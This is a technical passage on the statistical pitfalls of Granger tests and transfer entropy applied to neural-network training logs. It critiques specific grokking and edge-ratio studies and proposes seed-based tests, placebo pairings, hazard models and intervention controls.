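Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2026) present a newer method in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series*. It alternates between dividing the series into regimes and finding a causal graph within each. They prove that it can recover both under certain assumptions, and they report that it consistently outperformed other methods. They define a regime as a set of times with a stable causal structure. If causal structure means only which links exist, the earlier example in which X's effect on Y reverses sign has one regime, because the link is present throughout.

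Many causal-discovery methods also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Gong and colleagues show how this assumption can fail when X affects Z both directly and through Y. If the effect of X on Y is $a$, the effect of Y on Z is $b$, and the direct effect of X on Z is $c$, then X and Z are uncorrelated when $ab + c = 0$. Something similar could happen in training. A higher learning rate can lower the loss by speeding up progress, but it can also raise the loss by enlarging the fluctuations around the minimum. If the two effects cancelled, the learning rate would appear to have no effect on the loss.

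## Published Granger and transfer-entropy analyses of training runs

Xu reports a Granger link in GPT-2 that changes direction as the measurement window gets longer. The link involves the edge ratio, a measure of how the weights move. To compute it, Xu takes the changes in the weights between successive checkpoints, 200 steps apart, and stacks 10, 20 or 30 of them into a matrix. Each singular value of the matrix measures how far the weights moved along one direction, and the edge ratio is the third singular value divided by the fourth. The 60 checkpoints cover steps 13,800 to 25,600 of a single run.

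| Window | Direction | F | p | Error removed | Implied lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | Ratio to loss | 3.3 | 0.046 | 13.4% | 2 |
| 10 updates | Loss to ratio | 54.4 | $1.7\times10^{-12}$ | 71.7% | 2 |
| 20 updates | Ratio to loss | 11.2 | 0.002 | 23.8% | 1 |
| 20 updates | Loss to ratio | 2.2 | 0.093 | 24.8% | 4 |
| 30 updates | Ratio to loss | 3.4 | 0.032 | 44.4% | 4 |
| 30 updates | Loss to ratio | 10.4 | 0.003 | 28.6% | 1 |

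With the shortest window, the loss predicts the ratio. With the middle one, only the ratio predicts the loss, and with the longest, each significantly predicts the other. According to Xu, the ratio becomes a leading indicator with longer windows because they cover more of the training history.

### Lag orders and selection

Xu doesn't state the lag orders, but the other figures determine them. If the extra metric removes a share $R$ of the restricted regression's squared error, then

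$$F = \frac{R/m}{(1-R)/(T-2m-1)}.$$

The 60 checkpoints give 59 updates, which form 50, 40 or 30 windows. If $T$ is the number of windows minus $m$, only the lag orders in the last column reproduce the published $F$ values.

For 20 updates, the test of whether the ratio predicts the loss uses one lag, while the test of whether the loss predicts the ratio uses four. Adding past values of the loss reduced the error in predicting the ratio by a slightly larger percentage than the reduction in the other direction. That larger reduction isn't significant because four irrelevant lags would remove about 13 percent of the error by chance, compared with about 3 percent for one. Using the same number of lags in both directions would make the results easier to compare. How Xu chose the number of lags also matters, because trying one to four and keeping the smallest p-value gives a false positive about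 10 percent of the time instead of 5.

Xu also chose which ratio of neighbouring singular values to test by its correlation with the validation loss. The ratio of the third to the fourth had the highest correlation, at 0.87, and the ratio of the second to the third, which mattered most in a smaller model, had the lowest, at 0.21. The p-values aren't adjusted for this choice. Even without this problem, a Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers the cutoff to 0.008, which the results with p = 0.046 and p = 0.032 don't meet.

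### The switch at step 17,800

The paper reports no stationarity test, but its other results show that both series have a break. When the training data and the learning-rate schedule changed at step 17,800, the validation loss dropped within one row by at least 40 times its average change per row in any other part of the log. Xu compared the edge ratio before and after the switch and obtained a t statistic of 14.9, which the paper presents as evidence that the ratio can detect a change of data but which is equally evidence that the ratio's mean isn't constant.

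The ratio changed fastest at step 18,000, one row after the loss dropped. Two pulses one row apart can create a false link, as in the earlier example of two unrelated random walks. With 48 usable rows and pulses about 16 noise standard deviations high, using the first pulse to predict the second would remove 72 percent of the squared error, as much as the loss removes in Xu's strongest result. The test result may depend almost entirely on the switch. Adding a dummy variable for the affected rows, or dropping them, would show whether any link remains.

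### Which updates each value contains

The apparent direction also depends on which step Xu assigns to each window. The paper's definition labels a window by its first update. If the tests used this label, the ten-update ratio at step 16,000 would contain updates up to step 18,000, so past values of the ratio would include updates made after the loss reading they are meant to predict. Longer windows would extend further into the future, which could produce the reported reversal.

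*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper on the theory, doesn't resolve this, because it defines one window that runs forward from its label and another that runs backward.

Two results suggest that Xu labelled the GPT-2 windows near their end. The paper reports local correlations up to step 25,000, but if each ten-update window were labelled by its first update, the last label would be no later than 23,600. Xu also split the updates in each window into two sets and checked whether both gave the same position for the edge. The disagreements were concentrated between steps 18,200 and 19,400. Windows that end at those steps contain updates from both before and after the switch, while windows that start there contain only updates from after it.

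A look-ahead of one row is still possible. The companion paper labels each update by the checkpoint where it starts, so even a backward window labelled 17,600 would include the update from step 17,600 to 17,800.

One of Xu's joint tests makes this worth checking. With ten-update windows, adding the past values of the edge ratio minus one and of the number of directions that account for 95 percent of the movement removed 89.5 percent of the squared error in predicting the loss. If the loss moved evenly between the values that Xu gives, the drop at the switch makes up about 98 percent of its squared changes, so removing that much error would require predicting the drop. Because the experimenter imposed the switch, metrics from earlier updates could hardly predict the drop, but metrics from the update made during the switch could.

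Coincidence is another possible explanation. The regression has ten coefficients for 47 rows, so unusual values just before the switch might have fitted the drop by chance. Xu has published the code, so a reader can check which labels the tests used.

### Three windows, three stretches of training

Longer windows also need more updates before they produce a first value. If Xu labelled each window by its last step, the three pairs of tests cover different parts of the run.

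| Window | Steps covered | Updates before the switch only | Updates from both sides | Updates after the switch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 15,800–25,600 | 10 rows | 9 rows | 31 rows |
| 20 updates | 17,800–25,600 | none | 19 rows | 21 rows |
| 30 updates | 19,800–25,600 | none | 19 rows | 11 rows |

Only the 10-update sample then contains the drop in loss. The direction reverses between 10 and 20 updates, so the reversal may come from losing the drop rather than from the window's length. Running all the tests on the 30 rows that the samples share would distinguish the two explanations. If the labels are one row earlier, the 20-update sample also contains the drop, as the first value that the one-lag test predicts, so that result could also depend heavily on a single row.

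The switch affects the longer windows too, because the ratio mixes updates from before and after it for much of the sample. The companion paper's theory assumes that the main directions of movement, and the distance moved along them, change slowly over a window. A change of data inside the window may break that assumption. The validation loss reaches its minimum at step 22,000 and then rises as the model overfits, so its trend reverses in all three samples.

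The relationship between the metrics isn't stable either. Their short-window correlation changed from negative to positive at the switch, then became negative again during overfitting, between −0.53 and −0.78. The individual values mean little because each comes from only seven rows, and two smooth curves will often have a correlation near 1 or −1 over so few rows even if they are unrelated. But two changes of sign are a good reason not to fit one set of coefficients to the whole log.

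Xu found a similar change of lag in a model with 51 million parameters, using correlations after subtracting a cubic trend. The loss led the ratio by one row with a window of 10 and by two with 15, while the ratio led the loss by one row with 20 and by four with 25. However, the peak correlations at windows of 15 and 25 were only −0.09 and −0.15, so those two lags are close to arbitrary. The peak correlation also varied between random seeds. With a window of 10, its absolute value was 0.74 for one seed but between 0.19 and 0.50 for the other three.

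Xu concedes that at this scale the edge ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss directly. More checkpoints would increase the statistical power, which Xu warns is limited, but wouldn't correct for the break at the switch or a look-ahead in the labels.

### Fifteen runs with the same two pulses

Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 multilayer perceptrons on modular addition for 100,000 steps and logged them every 500 steps. They ran Granger tests on the changes in test accuracy and in the effective rank of the first weight matrix, using an information criterion to choose the number of lags, up to four. In augmented Dickey-Fuller tests, the changes in rank were stationary in only 8 of the 15 seeds, and the changes in accuracy were stationary in 13. They therefore differenced the series further until every one passed, then repeated the analysis.

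| Series | Accuracy predicts rank | Mean F | Rank predicts accuracy | Mean F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First differences | 15 of 15 seeds | 24.8 | 6 of 15 seeds | 2.8 |
| After further differencing | 15 of 15 seeds | 19.8 | 4 of 15 seeds | 2.4 |

The finding that accuracy leads rank is consistent across seeds and holds after the extra differencing. The six rejections in the reverse direction are harder to interpret. If rank had no predictive value and the tests were valid, an average of fewer than one of the 15 seeds would give a significant result, and six or more would do so in about one in 19,000 such studies. The results therefore don't show that influence runs only from accuracy to rank. The six rejections could reflect weak feedback from rank to accuracy, or false positives from series that still violate the tests' assumptions.

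The second explanation is plausible because the Dickey-Fuller test doesn't check for constant variance. Test accuracy was below 5 percent until step 8,000 and reached 100 percent by step 15,000. About 14 of the 200 rows therefore contain nearly all the variation in accuracy, and further differencing doesn't spread that variation over the other rows.

The lag order also limits what the tests can detect. Four lags cover 2,000 steps, but effective rank fell fastest about 9,700 steps (19 rows) after the grokking onset, so the regression can't connect these two events directly. It must be using something closer to the jump in accuracy, probably a small change at the onset, when effective rank stopped growing and began to fall. After that, the rank's own past could account for much of the rest of the decline.

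With 15 seeds, the order can't be a chance result of one run, but it could still be an artefact of the curves' shapes, because the onset varied by only about 300 steps between seeds and all the runs went through the same sequence. Mehendale and Chopra's own reservation about the two pulses therefore still applies.

Mehendale and Chopra also report a simpler comparison that treats each run as one observation. Effective rank first fell below 99 percent of its running maximum after the onset in every run, by an average of 6,367 steps (t = 7.6). This supports the same order without counting thousands of flat steps as evidence, but it still depends on how one dates the start of the fall. They base their causal conclusion on experiments that limit the rank directly.

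### Transfer entropy in tensor networks

Transfer entropy extends the idea of a Granger test to nonlinear relationships. It measures how much the past of X reduces the uncertainty about the next value of Y, beyond what Y's own past provides:

$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}}),$$

where $H$ is the conditional entropy. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances, the measure of strength introduced earlier for Granger causality.

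Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, studied two classifiers that store a very large array of weights as a chain of small arrays. One learned to recognize dresses, sneakers and bags from the Fashion MNIST image set, and the other three types of land cover from satellite data. Each training sweep updates the chain from one end to the other and back. The classifiers have a mask for each of their three classes, and each mask has a value called the magnetization for every input feature. Pomarico and colleagues recorded these values once per sweep and measured transfer entropy between the masks.

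They used a nearest-neighbour estimator, which doesn't assume a linear relationship. For each sweep, it combines Y's next value with the pasts of X and Y into one point and finds the distance to the fourth-nearest point among those from other sweeps. It then counts the points within that distance using only selected coordinates, and calculates the transfer entropy from the average of these counts on a roughly logarithmic scale.

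The main text and the appendix give different coordinates for the counts. The appendix's general formula is correct and requires counts for Y's past alone, Y's past with its next value, and Y's past with X's past. The main text instead lists counts for Y's next value alone and for that value with each of the two pasts. Those counts would measure the information the two pasts share given Y's next value, not transfer entropy. The mistake may be only in the description.

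The estimator pools points from all the sweeps, so it treats them as draws from one distribution. But the distribution of the magnetizations clearly changes during training. In the Fashion MNIST classifier they developed their structure around sweep 10, and in the land-cover classifier they were close to zero until about sweep 50 and then jumped. Pomarico and colleagues describe no differencing, detrending or other treatment of this change. In a drifting series the nearest points tend to come from neighbouring sweeps, so two series can appear related just because both drift.

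The paper doesn't give the total number of sweeps either. With ten past values of X, each point has at least 12 coordinates. Even a run of 100 sweeps would supply only about 90 such points, too few for the nearest neighbours to be reliably close.

Pomarico and colleagues' main finding is that the sneaker mask influences the dress mask in Fashion MNIST. They call the evidence statistically significant because the average transfer entropy is more than one standard deviation higher than in the land-cover classifier. They computed 60 z-scores, one for each combination of six directions and ten history lengths, and the largest is 1.52. A single standard normal variable is at least that far from zero about 13 percent of the time, and picking the largest of 60 makes such a value more likely. One score rose to 2.78 when they averaged only over strongly magnetized features, but that restriction was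 a further choice among possible analyses.

Unlike a Granger test, these scores compare two datasets, so a high score could also mean that transfer entropy is unusually low for land cover. The standard deviations describe the spread across pairs of features within one classifier, such as the 1,296 pairs in Fashion MNIST, and those pairs all come from the same training run. A test for influence would compare the transfer entropy with its value in series that cannot influence each other.

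Timing could explain the difference more simply. In Fashion MNIST, the sneaker mask became magnetized a few sweeps before the dress mask, while all three land-cover masks changed together. A measure that increases when X changes earlier would tend to be higher for Fashion MNIST, even if sneakers were merely easier to learn. As in the accuracy and rank tests, the direction may only reflect which curve changed first.

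The classifier may also not have grokked in the usual sense, which means generalizing long after fitting the training data completely. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70 percent. A second information measure, which tracks whether the three output scores carry overlapping information, had a small peak one sweep before the jump. Pomarico and colleagues describe the peak as forecasting the transition, but it also appeared in the land-cover classifier, which overfitted instead of generalizing.

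### A checklist for reading such results

A reader can usually make the following checks from the paper and its code.

1. Count the events as well as the rows. If each metric jumps once per run, a longer flat stretch adds almost no evidence about direction.
2. Work out which rows each test used, after losses to the measurement window, differencing and lags. Results from different stretches of training aren't directly comparable.
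3. Find the first and last update behind each logged value. Everything in the predictor must come from before the value it predicts.
4. Look for the lag order in each direction and the rule for choosing it. If the paper omits the order, try to recover it from F, p and the share of error removed.
5. Compare the number of coefficients with the number of rows, and convert the lags to optimizer steps. A test cannot directly link events further apart than its longest lag.
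6. Check that stationarity tests cover both metrics, and find out what happened to series that failed. A pass doesn't rule out changing variance or a changing link.
7. Mark every change of data, batch size and learning-rate schedule inside the sample. The result should survive a suitable dummy variable or the removal of the affected rows.
8. Count the metrics, windows, lag orders and subsets that the researchers tried. Include any metric they selected because it tracked the outcome.
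9. Compare the share of error removed in both directions, using the same lags. One significant and one nonsignificant p-value don't establish a one-way influence.
10. Identify the comparison behind the p-value or z-score. It should represent series with no link but with similar trends, jumps and noise.
11. Count the independent runs, and check whether any experiment changed one metric directly. Many layers, features or rows from one run are not separate replications.

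## Repeated seeds, placebo pairings and interventions

A researcher who trains neural networks can repeat an experiment with a new random seed, whereas economists have only one history of prices and output to test. Repeating runs takes little computing time when the networks are small. Xu's study of grokking in modular arithmetic includes a sweep of 108 runs, and the whole study can be reproduced in about nine hours on one Apple computer. With repeated runs, a researcher doesn't need stationarity over time and can measure a test's false-positive rate instead of assuming it.

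### Fitting a VAR across seeds

Neuroscientists often show a subject the same stimulus hundreds of times. The brain's response to each showing isn't stationary, but it follows roughly the same course every time, so they can fit a VAR across the repetitions at each moment after the stimulus. Seeds can take the place of repetitions. For seed $i$ at row $t$, the full regression is

$$Y_{i,t} = a_{0,t} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{j,t}\,Y_{i,t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_{j,t}\,X_{i,t-j} + u_{i,t}.$$

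The sample is now the $N$ seeds, and every coefficient can change from row to row. The intercept $a_{0,t}$ absorbs the schedule's effect on the average of Y at each row. In the shared-shift example, all seeds have the same level at each row, so the shift creates no false link and F averages about 1. The size of the noise can also change during the run, as long as it is similar across seeds at each row.

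F has $m$ and $N-2m-1$ degrees of freedom, so a test with two lags needs at least six seeds, and many more for useful power. The table gives the approximate number of seeds needed to detect a link 80 percent of the time with one lag, if X and the noise both have variance 1.

| Coefficient of X | Seeds, testing one row chosen in advance | Seeds, testing 200 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 90 |
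| 0.25 | 130 | 330 |

The last column uses a Bonferroni correction. If the coefficients barely change over a few rows, pooling those rows reduces the number of seeds needed. Five consecutive rows from 30 seeds give 150 points, enough to detect a coefficient of 0.25 in one stretch chosen in advance.

Lasting differences between seeds can still create a false link. Suppose each seed has its own level, with variance 1 across seeds, and both metrics equal that level plus independent noise of variance 1. The past values of X and Y are then two noisy measurements of the level, just as they were when the level shifted over time, so past X helps predict Y. With 35 seeds and one lag, F is about 4 before the contribution of chance, close to the cutoff of 4.15.

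Progress towards grokking is one such difference between seeds. Mehendale and Chopra observed grokking in 29 transformers. At step 10,000, 12 of them had passed the onset of grokking and 17 had not. In the input weights of the feed-forward block, an average of 43 singular directions carried 99 percent of the sum of squared singular values in the 12 networks past onset, compared with 77 in the other 17. At that step, any two metrics that change at grokking would be correlated across seeds.

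Their MLPs suit the method better because they all grokked at nearly the same time. But with four lags, 15 seeds leave only six degrees of freedom. Test accuracy also varied enough across seeds to be useful only during the jump, which covered about 14 of the 200 rows.

### Variation in the onset

Differences in timing between seeds make it harder to fit a VAR across them, but they can help separate two explanations for the fall in effective rank. The fall might follow memorization after a fixed delay, or it might accompany grokking. A single run can't distinguish these, because memorization and grokking each happen only once. In the transformers, every network had memorized its training data by step 250, while the onset ranged from step 6,500 to 21,000.

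The steepest fall in rank followed the onset closely. The correlation between the steps at which they occurred was 0.99, and the slope was 1.02, with a 95 percent interval of 0.98 to 1.07. The gap between them had a standard deviation of 506 steps, compared with 4,234 for the gap between memorization and the steepest fall. The spread of the gap is more informative than the correlation because, with onsets spread out by about 4,100 steps, any event that stays within about 500 steps of the onset will have a correlation near 0.99.

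Mehendale and Chopra defined the timing measure on 15 seeds and then trained 15 more. In the new seeds, the steepest fall came an average of 850 steps after the onset. It came after the onset in 14 seeds and at the onset in the other.

Networks that memorized without grokking compressed much less. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60 percent in the transformers that grokked and by 15 to 23 percent in the seven that didn't. Six of those seven used a lower weight decay. The seventh differed only in its seed, so it gives the cleanest comparison, and its rank fell by 15 percent.

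These results rule out a fixed delay after memorization. They don't show whether grokking causes compression, since a third change in the network could produce both at about the same time.

### Placebo pairings

A placebo pairing tests metric X from one seed against metric Y from another. The two networks cannot influence each other, but they share a schedule and a typical course of training. Fifteen seeds give 210 such pairings, and the fraction in which the test rejects the null hypothesis estimates its real false-positive rate. In the shared-shift example, placebo pairings would give an F of about 25, the same as the original pair, which would show that the result came from the shift.

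The 210 pairings aren't independent, because each log appears in many of them. A permutation test takes this into account:

1. Calculate the average F over the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the X logs among the seeds and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose average is at least as large as the real one's.

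Three seeds have only six arrangements, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.17. Four seeds allow 0.04 and five allow 0.008.

Placebo pairings keep what all seeds share but lose what is specific to a run, including the time of its jump. This makes them too weak a baseline when jump times vary widely. For example, pairing accuracy from a network that grokked at step 7,000 with rank from one that grokked at step 18,000 misaligns the two changes. The real pairs will then have a larger F statistic even if neither metric influences the other.

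The remedy is to pair seeds with similar onsets, or to shift one log so that the onsets coincide. Two of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, seeds 17 and 19, both grokked at step 7,500, and in both the rank fell fastest 750 steps later, so exchanging their rank logs would hardly change the timing. If F stayed as large after such exchanges, the link would reflect the usual order of events at grokking and would not be evidence of influence within a run. The MLPs need little matching, since the standard deviation of their onsets is smaller than one logging interval. A placebo test would therefore be a good check on the finding that accuracy predicted rank in all 15 MLPs.

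Placebo pairings also reveal trends caused by the optimizer settings. In the transformers, weight decay alone shrank the initial weights to about 2 percent of their size by step 4,000. This lowered the effective rank of the feed-forward input weights to about 60 percent of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked. A metric that drifts early in training could seem to predict this fall equally well in its own run and in a run with a different seed.

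### Predicting which seed groks next

A hazard model suits an event that happens once. It estimates the chance that a network groks at the next row, given that it hasn't grokked yet, and tests whether a metric's past value changes that chance. The statistician David Cox's version compares only the networks that are still waiting. If one of them groks at a given row, the probability that it is seed $i$ is

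$$\frac{e^{\beta X_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta X_k}},$$

where $X$ is the metric at the previous row and the sum covers all the waiting seeds. Suppose three seeds are waiting, with values of 0, 1 and 2, and each extra unit of X doubles the hazard, so that $\beta = \ln 2$. Their weights are 1, 2 and 4, and the third seed has a 57 percent chance of grokking first.

Adding the same amount to every seed's metric doesn't change the result of this formula. A steady rise shared by every run therefore doesn't count as evidence that the metric predicts grokking, although it would set off an alarm in all of them. The formula also allows the overall rate of grokking to vary in any way over time, as it clearly did in the transformers with the standard weight decay. Eighteen had not yet grokked at step 10,000. Eight of them did in the next 2,500 steps, one of the remaining ten in the following 2,500, and seven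 of the remaining nine in the 5,000 after that.

A network that hasn't grokked when training stops stays in the comparison until that point, so the model still uses data from failed runs. Runs with different weight decay need separate baselines because weight decay affects how soon they grok.

The test's power depends on the number of onsets, not the number of rows. If X has variance 1 among the waiting seeds, detecting a given $\beta$ 80 percent of the time takes about $7.8/\beta^2$ onsets. An effect that doubles the hazard for each standard deviation of the metric therefore takes 16 or 17 onsets to detect. With 29 onsets, the smallest effect detectable at that rate multiplies the hazard by about 1.7 per standard deviation, and with five onsets, by about 3.5.

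The model should also include current test accuracy. In the transformers, accuracy averaged 16 percent at 3,000 steps before the onset and 82 percent at 500 steps before it. A metric measured at the last row before the onset can therefore predict the onset merely by reflecting a rise that has already begun. Including accuracy serves the same purpose as including Y's own past in a Granger test.

### Rank caps and their control

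A hazard model can show that a metric predicts grokking, but finding out whether changing the metric would change the onset requires an experiment. Mehendale and Chopra ran one by limiting the rank of a weight matrix from the start of training. They replaced the matrix with a product $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so the product's rank cannot exceed $r$. If low rank caused grokking, the limit should make grokking start earlier.

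Writing a matrix as a product also changes how it trains. Gradient steps on $A$ and $B$ don't move the product as a gradient step on the matrix itself would. Weight decay on the two factors also penalizes the sum of the product's singular values. The correct comparison is therefore a control with the same factorization but no limit on rank. The MLP results show why this matters:

| First layer of the MLP | Mean onset | Against the ordinary network | Against the factorized control |
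|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12,483 | – | – |
| Factorized, no limit | 1,667 | 7.5 times sooner | – |
| Factorized, rank at most 64 | 2,450 | 5.1 times sooner | 1.5 times later |
| Factorized, rank at most 32 | 4,133 | 3.0 times sooner | 2.5 times later |

Low rank slows grokking down relative to the control, but comparing the capped networks only with the ordinary one would suggest that it speeds grokking up. With a rank limit of 16 or less, the MLP did not grok within 100,000 steps.

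The control also differs from the ordinary MLP in effective rank, which started at about 93 rather than 115 and dipped to 77 around step 330. Two results count against the idea that this early dip made the control grok so soon. The networks capped at 64 and 32 had even lower rank and grokked later. In a different experiment, Mehendale and Chopra kept the ordinary matrix and added a penalty on the sum of its singular values. By step 11,500 the penalty had lowered effective rank from 116 to 79, and it delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

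The caps are a fairer test in the transformer, whose solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input weights and 8 in the embedding. The MLP's solution uses nearly all of its directions, so any cap takes away something it needs. The transformer results come from five seeds per setting:

| Matrix | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None factorized | – | 5 | 10,500 |
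| Feed-forward input | none | 5 | 14,100 |
| Feed-forward input | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Feed-forward input | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Feed-forward input | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Feed-forward input | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | none | 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 or 8 | 0 of 10 | – |

The averages leave out runs that never grokked, which makes some caps look helpful. With the embedding capped at 24, the four runs that grokked did so about 1,700 steps sooner on average than the control. If the failed run is counted as grokking at step 25,000, when the main runs ended, the average rises to 18,050, the same as the control's. A hazard model would account for the failed runs properly.

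Only five of the 20 runs with a capped embedding grokked, compared with all five controls. If the caps made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about 0.5 percent of the time. The evidence on small changes in timing is much weaker, because the onset of grokking varies so much between seeds that five runs per group would reliably detect only a shift of about 8,000 steps or more. The experiment gives no sign that low rank helps, but it can't exclude a modest speed-up from the mildest cap. A cap from the first step also differs from compression that arises late in training, because it restricts the network while it is still learning a solution.

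### Removing the late fall in rank

Other experiments in the same study tested the reverse, whether grokking is enough to cause compression. The timing suggests that it might be, since rank fell after the onset of grokking in every MLP, and Granger tests gave the same order.

Mehendale and Chopra continued three MLP runs from step 20,000, well after grokking, with different optimizers. When they raised the small constant in AdamW's denominator from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, effective rank ended at 117.8 instead of 104.8. Plain gradient descent with the original effective learning rate lowered effective rank to 108.3, and adding momentum lowered it to 103.8. Test accuracy stayed at 100 percent throughout.

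Changing weight decay from the start of training gave a similar result. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 moved the onset only from step 12,700 to step 13,400, but shrank the later fall in rank from 14.9 percent to 0.5 percent. An MLP can therefore grok at almost the same step while its rank barely falls. The Granger link from accuracy to rank was consistent across 15 seeds, but all of them used the same optimizer settings.

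### Interventions on the commutator defect

The commutator defect rises before grokking, which makes it a candidate cause. Xu tried to trigger grokking in modular arithmetic by pushing the weights along the commutator direction. This direction is the difference between the end points of two gradient steps taken in opposite orders. The pushes started at step 500 and were 50 to 500 times as large as a gradient step. Control runs received equally large pushes in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200, so neither kind of push had a noticeable effect.

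Xu also weakened part of the gradient. A completed run supplied 16 main directions of weight movement. In a new run, the program split each gradient into a part within those directions, $g_\parallel$, and the rest, $g_\perp$, and trained on

$$g_\parallel + (1-s)\,g_\perp.$$

At $s = 0.75$, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later than usual, and at $s = 1$ none of 12 runs grokked. With 16 random directions, intermediate values of $s$ changed the onset by less than 50 steps, but $s = 1$ again prevented grokking. Xu concludes that the learned directions matter at intermediate strengths, while full projection onto any 16 of 290,000 dimensions is too restrictive.

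The random control is weaker than it seems because sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient. The formula therefore multiplies nearly the whole gradient by $1-s$, which AdamW's rescaling of each step would largely undo. The learned directions contain more of the gradient, so projecting onto them changes the relative sizes of its components. A better control would use other directions that contain the same share of the gradient.

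Full projection may also stop the network from learning anything. At Xu's settings, weight decay shrinks the weights to about 2 percent of their original size in 4,000 steps unless gradient updates counteract it. A run that fails to grok under full projection may no longer fit even its training data, so training accuracy needs to be reported alongside the onset.

In Xu's second paper, the same approach gave different results on SCAN and Dyck. Each intervened run started from the same initial weights as a baseline run:

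| Condition | What it does | SCAN, grokking step | Dyck, grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary training | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Kick | Pushes the weights once along the commutator direction | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Noise | Repeatedly adds noise perpendicular to the gradient | 8,500 | About 40 percent sooner |
| Projection | Removes the gradient outside the learned directions | 28,500 | 4,500 |
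| Penalty | Discourages the gradient outside those directions | Did not grok | Delayed, much like projection |

Xu concludes that gradient flow outside the learned directions is necessary in all three kinds of task, because suppressing it always delays or prevents grokking. Amplifying the defect has no effect in modular arithmetic, helps on Dyck, and helps on SCAN only if the disturbance is mild. Xu suggests that the effect of amplification depends on how easily a network can reach the general solution.

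The reported speed-up on SCAN is uncertain. Xu puts it at 32 percent relative to the fastest baseline seed, but going from step 9,500 to step 8,500 is a gain of only 11 percent. A 32 percent gain would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. In the same paper's main experiments, three ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the run with added noise.

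On Dyck, unmodified runs at the same learning rate grokked as late as step 7,500, so a delay to step 4,500 is well within the range between seeds. The kick's speed-up to step 1,500 is outside that range. Starting from the same initial weights makes the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report how many seeds received each intervention. It also doesn't test kicks in random directions, so the speed-up may have had nothing to do with the defect. On SCAN, the supposedly softer penalty prevented grokking while the projection only delayed it, which suggests that the two interventions differ in more than strength.

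### What else an intervention changes

An intervention on one metric nearly always changes others, and the control has to share those side effects.

| Intervention | What else may change | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Rank cap | The path of the optimizer, the effect of weight decay, the network's capacity | The same factorization without a cap |
| Kick or added noise | Weight norm, training loss, the optimizer's stored averages | Equal disturbances in random directions |
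| Gradient projection | Size of the update, ability to fit the training data | Other directions with the same share of the gradient |
| Penalty on a metric | Overall strength of regularization | A penalty of similar size on something else |
| New learning rate | Noise, persistence, weight decay per step | The new rate with the old decay per step |

Logging the target metric during the intervention also helps, because it shows how long the change lasts. If a kick raises the defect for only a few steps, a null result gives little evidence about the effects of a lasting rise.

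The natural spread of onsets determines how many runs such an experiment needs. In the transformers, the onset had a standard deviation of about 4,100 steps, so an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2,000-step shift would require about 67 seeds per group. In the MLPs, where the standard deviation was about 300 steps, seven seeds per group would be enough to detect a 500-step shift. Starting both groups from the same saved checkpoints reduces these numbers if runs from one checkpoint tend to grok at similar times. The researcher can measure that tendency by continuing a few checkpoints twice without intervention, changing only the data order.
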